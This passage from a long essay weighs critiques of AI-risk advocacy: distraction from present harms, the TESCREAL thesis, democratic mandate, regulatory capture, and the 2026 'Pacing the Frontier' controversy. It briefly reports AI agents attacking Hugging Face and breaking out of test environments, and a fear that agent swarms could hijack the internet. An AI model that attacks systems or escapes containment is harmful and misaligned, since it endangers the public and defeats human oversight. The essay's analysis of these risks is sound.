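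They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. This comparison is weaker, because causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette more useful, whereas a system clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to be worth buying. Their stronger evidence is a 2024 complaint to American financial regulators, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If OpenAI saw such warnings as free advertising, it had little reason to prevent them, though it may still have preferred vague warnings from its chief executive to specific ones from its staff.

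Some company warnings probably work as advertising. But MIRI has no product to sell and wants the companies to stop, so advertising is a poor explanation for its warnings. A company's motive for mentioning a danger also doesn't show whether the danger is real.

### Seven views in one acronym

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, adds a historical argument to the objection. Gebru is a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They asked why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They attributed this to seven overlapping views, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. The definitions below follow *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's critical reply in the magazine Asterisk.

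| View | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to extend their lives and abilities |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, very different kinds of minds |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | People can learn to form truer beliefs and make better decisions (a community that Yudkowsky founded) |
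| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Jaiswal (2025) summarises how Gebru and Torres connect these views to eugenics. The first eugenicists, inspired by the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. One of them was the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In the 1990s genetic engineering led to a second wave, whose supporters hoped to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard the seven views as part of this second wave.

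Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices persist. They quote offensive statements by leading figures, and point to the community's preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Billionaires sympathetic to the community's views have put tens of billions of dollars into them, which Gebru and Torres think has driven much of the work on AGI. In their account, people who promise that AGI will solve every problem and people who warn that it will kill everyone belong to the same movement. Both make AGI seem enormously important, which lets companies call themselves guardians of humanity's future while they release unsafe products.

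The paper also includes an argument about engineering. Engineers can test a bridge because everybody knows what it is supposed to do, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), other scholars extend the argument to the safety frameworks in which AI companies explain how they will handle dangerous models. They argue that the safety movement's concern with catastrophe has shaped these frameworks, and that the movement's ties to eugenics make it especially hard to address AI's harms to Black people.

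### Whether a shared history counts against a claim

Brennan agrees that the acronym can be useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would stand out to a medieval peasant more than their disagreements.

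Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these views as if they held them all. An effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to become a new kind of being. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't share these views, but the acronym makes this easy to forget.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also disputes the history in *Against TESCREALISM*, tracing effective altruism to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord rather than to eugenicists. This is a good defense of effective altruism but a weaker one of transhumanism, because Julian Huxley, who popularized the term "transhumanism", supported eugenics.

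Even where the history is accurate, it does not show that the claims are false. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation. Researchers who measure racial bias in software use those statistics today, and their origin does not make the results less reliable. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on IQ scores or on any ranking of human groups.

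History matters more when people decide what to aim for. "Aligned with humanity" can mean many things, and if the people who define the phrase share a prejudice, they may build that prejudice into the goal without noticing. The statements that Gebru and Torres collected are a good reason to check for this. But their recommendation to build AI for specific tasks doesn't depend on the history. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also calls for more specific goals, based on what makes for good science.

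Brennan thinks that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". In Brennan's view, whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe that AI could kill everyone within thirty years.

How much weight people give to future generations can determine how much present harm they will accept to reduce long-run risks. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, admitted that it was a problem if the best theories for weighing future people's interests seemed to justify atrocities in imaginary cases and unacceptable risks in real ones. The commenter thought time was better spent working on this problem than complaining about unfair critics.

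Brennan ends by tracing Torres's critique to a complete rejection of technological progress. Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, which would badly harm people who depend on new medicines. But this is also an argument about the criticism's origin, and the criticism could be right even if Torres is wrong about medicine.

### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of the distraction argument. According to the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

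They accept that executives are prominent in the debate but attribute this to the money and power executives already had. They note that academics and campaigners also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, however, called the statement "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). If executives signed it to get rules that would shut out smaller rivals, that would be a serious charge against them, but not against the academics.

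Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's image generator as evidence that companies still respond to present harms. When it produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google switched the feature off, and its chief executive called the pictures unacceptable. But that failure was public and embarrassing. Companies may be much slower to act on harms that customers don't see, such as the poor treatment of the workers who label their data.

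The evidence on legislation is better, and it shows that politicians could discuss extinction and still act on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, but signed a narrower law on the largest models a year later. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

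A committee of the British House of Lords agreed with the critics that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the supply of attention is always fixed. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still being funded. They conclude that claims of distraction are largely unsupported.

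Grunewald's evidence is about totals, and critics can reply that shares matter more. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI a month, 60 of them about present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, they publish 200, 80 of them about present harms. The number of stories about present harms has risen by a third, but their share has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent. The total better measures what the public can learn, but the share may matter more for a parliament that has time for only one AI bill.

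### What headlines do to people's worries

The best direct evidence comes from three experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely each was within ten years, or how significant its impact would be.

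The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-values in brackets are adjusted because, with many hypotheses tested at once, some would look significant by chance.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
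| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, in the first experiment, about immediate harm too. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check their earlier results, and the fall did not reappear. Judging from the published figures, the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so any distraction was small. Still, chance does not easily explain the difference between the two months. It may be because half of the May participants were British, or because each May participant rated only one statement of each kind, while the June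 participants rated them all.

In June, people considered immediate harm more likely than existential harm, regardless of what they had read. They also expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which may be another case of scope insensitivity.

People read only five headlines and answered right afterward, but in real life they may see such stories for months. They also rated their worries separately, so they could worry more about everything, whereas people with an evening to volunteer have to choose which problem to work on.

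### What editors, donors and legislators choose

The experiments measure what individuals worry about, but the objection is mostly about institutions. An editor could drop a story about biased policing for one about extinction even if no reader's opinions changed. Nobody seems to have measured such institutional shifts well. A researcher could count the articles, hearings and grants devoted to AI discrimination before and after a sudden wave of warnings, such as the one that followed Coxon's post, and compare the change with that over a similar period without such a wave.

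Money is the easiest part of the objection to examine. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, while investors put more than 7,000 times as much into generative AI in 2023 alone. Other safety organisations have much richer donors, but money they don't receive would not automatically go to research on bias. Brennan notes that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy support charities that help people alive today as well as future people. If such a donor gave up on AI safety, malaria prevention might gain more than AI ethics. AI safety and AI ethics compete directly for government grants and university posts in AI, so the risk of diversion is probably greater there.

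In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, treated it as part of the senator's "descent into doomerism". They would want a politician like Sanders to fight for exploited workers, and legislators' time is scarce, so the hours he spends on extinction could be a real loss to them. But he has also campaigned against job losses from AI and called for a moratorium on new data centres, and his concern about present harms seems to have grown alongside his concern about extinction.

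Coverage of long-run AI risks has risen and fallen. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, described how people had moved on from the warnings of 2023 and started using AI to plan birthday parties. If the warnings had been the main obstacle to action on present harms, such action should have become easier once they faded. The page has no figures on whether it did.

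The autumn of 2026 is a better test of this objection, though still a rough one. Coxon's post in September was the most prominent warning so far, yet two months later American voters still opposed data centres over energy bills and jobs.

People who want less regulation also call long-run worries a distraction. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that the idea of imminent AGI "has been a distraction and harmful". Critics like Bender want officials to shift their attention from extinction to workers and discrimination, but officials who agree that extinction is a distraction may instead do less about AI.

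### Shared causes and remedies

*AI Risks*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, sides with the critics on most points but says that a civilisation ought to be able to tackle more than one problem at a time. It argues that even people who fear that AI will kill them later should demand that it not exploit them now.

The two kinds of harm may also be directly connected. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI could make a catastrophe more likely without causing one by itself. Surveillance gives governments more power over citizens, and a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Competition between countries encourages them to neglect safety. Technology companies can also become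 powerful enough to resist governments, which may then be unable to stop them from training a dangerous model. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make Facebook and Google pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the link between present harms and existential risk as a hypothesis and don't estimate how large the effects are. The link is also stronger for some harms than for others. Concentrated power could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. A hiring program that rejects women doesn't make extinction noticeably more likely, but it does serious harm and deserves attention for that reason.

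Some remedies would help with both present harms and long-run risks. If companies had to test models before release, report accidents, admit outside inspectors and protect whistleblowers, regulators could learn about discrimination and about agents that break out of their test environments. Other remedies help with only one. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk. A few remedies conflict, since a company that restricts access to its model to keep it from criminals also makes it harder for independent researchers to check it for bias.

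On whether to build AGI, the critics are sometimes closer to MIRI than to the companies. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build it, and according to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. The critics' charge that "safety" serves as cover is therefore most damaging to advocates who work inside the companies and help build the next model. A legislator could vote for a halt because of concerns about workers and discrimination, about extinction, or about both.

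## The objection that nobody gave them the right

Some critics object that people who try to influence the Singularity have no mandate, because a small and unusual group has no business deciding everyone's future. Voters can remove a legislator who votes to halt AI, but nobody elected these advocates and nobody can vote them out, even though the event they hope to influence could change or end eight billion lives. Other critics accuse them of self-interest, because companies that warn about AI might profit from rules their rivals can't afford. Either accusation can be true without the other. A selfless group may still have no right to decide for other people, and a company that wants to hurt its rivals may still propose a law that an elected parliament would be right to pass.

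### Anissimov and The New Atlantis

In 2011 Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's media director, asked his blog's readers to support a careers network for people who wanted to reduce existential risk. Readers could give at least 5 per cent of their income or find a job through the network. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, was glad to see Anissimov putting up his own money and arguing in public, as interest groups in a democracy do.

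The approval lasted a day. Charles Stross, one of the novelists behind "rapture of the nerds", had published an essay that doubted the Singularity and suggested there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily. Anissimov replied that his side would do whatever it took, "within reason", to get a good Singularity. "Governments are not going to stop us," he wrote, and if one country shut them down, they would go to another. He told people who didn't want self-improving AI, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it."

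The New Atlantis called this "the logic of crusading totalitarianism". It compared Anissimov's Singularity to Marx's communism, as a goal that everybody must reach even though nobody can describe it. If the goal is necessary, it also determines which methods count as reasonable, and the communists came to accept any method.

The comparison to communists is exaggerated, since Anissimov threatened to emigrate, not to seize power, and his organisation had no AI to build. But the objection doesn't depend on that comparison. Anissimov claimed that a few programmers could irreversibly change everyone's life even after the public had refused, whereas an ordinary interest group accepts that it might lose.

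A commenter on the article agreed that reducing existential risk was a worthy cause but planned to donate to critics of transhumanism, believing its success would be "almost as terrible as physical human extinction". Anissimov and the commenter both wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but each might have considered the other's goal catastrophic.

### "Democratising Risk"

In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk themselves, criticised their whole field over this problem. They thought the study of global catastrophes was vital but rejected its most influential framework, which they called the techno-utopian approach. This framework combines transhumanism, longtermism and a utilitarian wish for as many happy lives as possible.

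If an existential catastrophe is any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and that potential includes settling the galaxy, then a peaceful civilisation that chose to stay on Earth forever would belong in the same category as extinction. Most people have never agreed to this definition. Cremer and Kemp argued that a field with such an unrepresentative moral outlook should not make policy for everyone, particularly because a belief in enormous stakes can make dangerous measures look reasonable. They were worried, for example, by Bostrom's suggestion that the world might need universal surveillance if a technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation.

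"Democratising Risk" recommended that existential risk researchers study how a catastrophe might happen separately from what kind of future is worth having, bring a wider range of people into the field, and make their policy advice more democratic.

Schubert and colleagues found the advocates far more likely than the public to consider extinction uniquely bad. But most people do think extinction would be bad, so a group that only wants to prevent it needs less of a mandate than one with plans for the galaxy's future.

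A harder problem arises if the public hears the warnings and decides to do little. Americans tend to give extinction a low priority, so democratic control might reduce the effort to prevent it. Advocates can try to change voters' minds, but those who intend to go ahead whatever voters decide have returned to Anissimov's position.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

Yudkowsky had already proposed an answer in 2004, called Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). He didn't want the programmers of the first superintelligence to choose humanity's future, so he suggested they build an AI that would work out what people would want under better conditions and then act on that.

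Sotala's *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* describes an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would predict what everyone would ultimately desire if they knew as much as a superintelligence, thought faster, had lived together for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then gradually guide the world towards a future that satisfied those desires as well as possible. If people would want the AI to leave them mostly alone, it would do so. Sotala argues that anyone who believes their own political system is best for everybody should be happy with CEV, since the AI would adopt that system if they were right, and that a perfect version would produce the same kind of world whoever built it.

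That last claim is true only once the builders have settled what the perfect version is. They must decide whether to include children, animals and people not yet born, how far to extrapolate, and how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. They must also decide how to add up desires. In Sotala's account, a small group that wants something intensely may overrule a larger group that doesn't care much. Suppose 70 people mildly prefer one future and 30 prefer another, three times as strongly. The first future wins by 70 to 30 if each person counts equally, but the second wins by 90 to 70 if strength counts. Two teams that made different choices could therefore produce different worlds, even if neither made a mistake in building its version.

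The other difficulty is that predicting people's consent is not the same as getting it. A surgeon may know that a patient would agree to an operation after reading all the research, but still has to ask. In an emergency, doctors can treat an unconscious patient without consent, and advocates could say that a race to superintelligence is an emergency too. But that exception is for patients who can't answer, whereas people can answer this question and some are already saying no.

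CEV is still fairer than having the builders give the AI their own values, but it won't satisfy people who want a say in the decision as well as a good result.

A second proposal, which the philosopher Toby Ord described in *The Precipice* (2020), is collective reflection. Once humanity had made itself safe from extinction, it would spend a long time, perhaps centuries, discussing what sort of future to create before doing anything irreversible. Real people would take part, and they could change their minds. But somebody would have to stop everyone else from acting in the meantime, and the economist Robin Hanson objected that this would take something close to a world government. The reflection would also begin only after the dangerous period, too late to authorise anything the advocates do now.

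### Who can say no

A procedure can gain a mandate even if the people who designed it had none. The men who drafted the American constitution in 1787 had been told only to revise the Articles of Confederation. They wrote a new constitution instead, but it took effect only after state conventions had debated and approved it. Its authority came from people who could have rejected it, although most Americans had no vote.

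By this standard, CEV fails if its builders switch it on without asking, however fair it is. A bill in Congress does much better, but it carries no mandate from the other 96 per cent of the world's population, whose lives would also depend on the result. An international treaty would do better still, but it would be slower, and some of the governments that signed it would be unelected.

Advocates can reply that AI developers already decide for everyone. No electorate approved the attempt to build superintelligence, and people who never use a chatbot would be in the same danger as those who do. This is a good reply for campaigners who want to stop the companies, because they are asking governments to take the decision away from a few executives. It doesn't help advocates inside the companies, because being careful doesn't give an engineer a public mandate.

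People who want a halt would also impose their choice on others, including patients who might die waiting for a cure. MIRI's demand for a halt would need a vote as much as OpenAI's plans do. But MIRI can't halt anything unless governments agree, whereas a company can train its next model without asking for permission.

Voters may distrust everyone in a position to steer AI. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 67 per cent of Americans did not trust the government to regulate AI and 60 per cent did not trust the companies.

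### How a safety rule can help a large company

Economists call it rent-seeking when a company tries to make money from favourable rules instead of better products. In regulatory capture, a related problem, a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

A safety rule can help a large company even if it applies equally to everyone. If the law requires an audit that costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million spends half. The large company may gain more from losing the start-up as a competitor than it spends on the audit.

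Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on the largest models puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Lawfare, a site about law and national security, notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare small companies working behind the frontier. Such exemptions answer much of the objection, but they help less when a start-up wants to compete at the frontier, because the company will eventually have to grow past the threshold.

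Sincere and selfish people often want the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle called them Baptists and bootleggers, after two groups that gained from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the legal shops were closed. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023. It is a good warning that bootleggers may help write the details of a law, but it can't be used to judge whether drinking is harmful.

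### "Pacing the Frontier"

The accusation of self-interest became a national argument in 2026. On 28 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

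In their letter, the AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a request to slow down, which is more than the employees asked for. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as a way to slow down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

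The letter is poor evidence of a plot by large companies. Some signatories worked at start-ups such as Thinking Machines, which expensive rules could hurt. The letter also asked for research, not a licensing system. But employees who own shares in a leading company could still gain if a later slowdown protected its position.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he gave two reasons for slowing down and proposed three steps. The first reason was that AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors since about the summer. The second was his fear that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

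1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step caused the most trouble, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also said that Anthropic's earlier calls for regulation had led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

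### The accusation of a cartel

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered the next day. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they should slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he wrote. He argued that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that if they didn't, everyone would know they had only wanted to capture the regulator.

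Others repeated the charge more harshly. Dossier, a partisan newsletter, accused the companies of wanting to "pull the ladder up behind them". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* made a more specific case about the evaluators. It reported that METR, which Amodei had named as an example, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found that funder, has since joined Anthropic, and his wife is the company's president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine also reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

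Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, made the most thoughtful version of this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that it hadn't stopped him from preparing to take Anthropic public. He argued that Amodei's proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Karpf also doubted that evaluators would stay independent if they sat beside Anthropic's employees, did similar work for a fifth of the pay and could apply for a job there. Bank supervisors can do their work because the law requires banks to admit them, but Karpf expected the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

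If Anthropic chooses the evaluators and can withdraw their access, they may give useful advice, but they can't overrule Anthropic on the public's behalf, which again raises the question of a mandate.

Another dispute was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, several technology companies signed a letter defending them. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noticed that Anthropic hadn't signed. Three days later Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned that powerful models could help authoritarian governments and criminals, but said the company had never advocated a ban. Anthropic's safety argument also serves its commercial interest, because free models compete with the ones it sells. Defending open-weight models likewise serves companies that sell chips or cloud services to the people who run them.

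### Trump, Vance and Beijing

Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to be begging the government to regulate them, and that it came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported the remarks and added that none of the companies had yet named a model it would delay.

Trump refused to support a slowdown, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, six companies signed his voluntary accord, promising to work with independent auditors and prevent their systems from hacking. After the meeting, Trump said the industry could police itself because its leaders "love our country", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. The article also cites the campaign group Public Citizen's finding that the executives at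 the meeting had together given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and other projects linked to him.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times made its own accusation of self-interest, calling Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). It had some grounds for this, since Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

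### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and their firm, which invests in OpenAI, gave the group a combined $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

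The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million to Leading the Future but dropped the plan in September. In an internal message that the New York Times obtained, Brockman wrote that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, took this as proof that "the pressure is working". He was probably right about the pressure, but Brockman didn't say he had changed his mind about regulation, and the group kept the first $25 million.

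Brockman was also among the executives who signed Trump's accord, while OpenAI was publicly asking for federal safety rules. OpenAI said his donation was personal, and he had written in 2025 that supporting AI did not mean opposing regulation. A person could consistently want one national law and dislike a patchwork of state laws, which is roughly what Leading the Future says it wants. Charlie Blaettler, whose group Guardrails Alliance exists to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that such leaders only "pay lip service to regulation".

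On the other side, Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override the states' AI rules. The two groups together spent $52.6 million on safe seats, where the primary usually decides who wins. The Times found that candidates backed by the four main AI super PACs had almost always won. Whatever the donors' motives, a few rich people and companies were helping to choose the legislators who would regulate them, and a bill passed by such a Congress carries a weaker mandate than one passed by a Congress elected without their money.

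### What a sincere warning would cost

Sacks was right to look for behaviour that requires a sacrifice, because insincere companies can talk as easily as sincere ones. But his test is better at confirming sincerity than at exposing insincerity, since a sincere company might refuse to slow down alone for fear that a less careful rival would overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem in July as a prisoner's dilemma.

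Suppose a sincere company would delay a model on its own 40 per cent of the time and a purely self-interested one would do so 10 per cent of the time (these numbers are invented). Someone who starts with even odds that a company is sincere should become 80 per cent confident of it if the company delays. If it doesn't, their confidence should fall only to 40 per cent, because most sincere companies wouldn't have delayed either.

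Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it gave up nearly half of it.

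The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than that. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during it. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, so the company had already raised its money. If a self-interested company would make such a small and popular sacrifice 30 per cent of the time, the delay should raise an even-handed observer's confidence only from 50 to 57 per cent.

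The law Amodei proposed that day is more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for risk assessments before training, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules to pace development in general. Under his proposal, the government could stop a company from using a dangerous model even internally. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. But in passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the law to shield it from lawsuits and to stop states from passing stricter rules.

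Selfish explanations are possible even here. Fifty different state laws are a nuisance for Anthropic but could be ruinous for a small rival. The proposed law might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's own experimental waiting period is 14 days. A sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would one that wanted its rivals to wait too.

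Timing is also evidence about Amodei's motives. He was working on AI risk by 2016, years before he had a company to protect, so Anthropic's profits can't have caused his original concern. His support for slowing down is more recent. In 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, he thought a pause made little sense. He had changed his mind by September 2026, when Karpf considered Anthropic the leader. Amodei explains the change by saying that earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also endorsed the September essay even though their companies were behind, which would be hard to explain if the plan helped only the leader.

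The same test applies to people who oppose the rules.

| Conduct | Cost to those responsible | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic asks for audits like those it already does | Small | Rivals pay more |
| Anthropic wants to keep its liability and stricter state laws | Lawsuits and extra rules | Trust, and trouble for small rivals |
| Anthropic delays a model by six weeks | Part of its lead | Good publicity |
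| Brockman signs a voluntary accord | Almost nothing | A chance to avoid binding rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders fund Leading the Future | $50 million | Lighter rules for companies they invest in |
| Sacks tells the companies to slow down alone | Nothing | No new regulation |

Money spent to win favourable rules is an investment, so the $50 million is weak evidence about sincerity, as is Anthropic's $40 million taken alone. On this evidence, Anthropic has done more things that a purely selfish actor would avoid than its opponents have. The opponents may still be sincere, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent it. Karpf also made much the same accusation without a stake in any AI company.

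The accusations continued after the second essay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) shared a joke that the essay's real title was "We Must Regulate My Competition". Casar replied to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts, and promoted the bill he and Bernie Sanders had written to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Anthropic could hardly profit from that law and has not asked for it. Amodei says halting AI is neither feasible nor desirable.

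Voters can judge a bill without knowing what Amodei really thinks, because they can read whom it exempts, whether companies remain liable, and who chooses and pays the evaluators. Mowshowitz, who supports embedded evaluators, reports that under Anthropic's voluntary version, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

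## The objection that the advocates make things worse

Sincere advocates with a public mandate could still increase the danger they want to reduce. They might work on the wrong kind of AI, convince ambitious people that superintelligence is worth racing for, or frighten somebody into violence. Many critics who make these charges worry about AI themselves, so advocates can't answer them just by showing that the danger is real.

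### Karnofsky's three objections

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong in 2012 because people kept asking GiveWell about the Institute. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause, but he thought the Institute's work would probably not affect that risk, and that any effect it did have would be to increase it.

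The Institute wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness and either use it to build a superintelligence or give it to others who might build one. Such a machine would have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and would do whatever led to the highest score. The programmers would have to find a formula that gave its highest scores to outcomes good for people.

Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had a seemingly airtight argument that its machine was Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if the Institute then switched the machine on. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who compared the problem with cryptography. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof, or discover that their definition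 of "secure" was wrong. They have had decades to improve their methods, but the builders of a superintelligence might get only one attempt.

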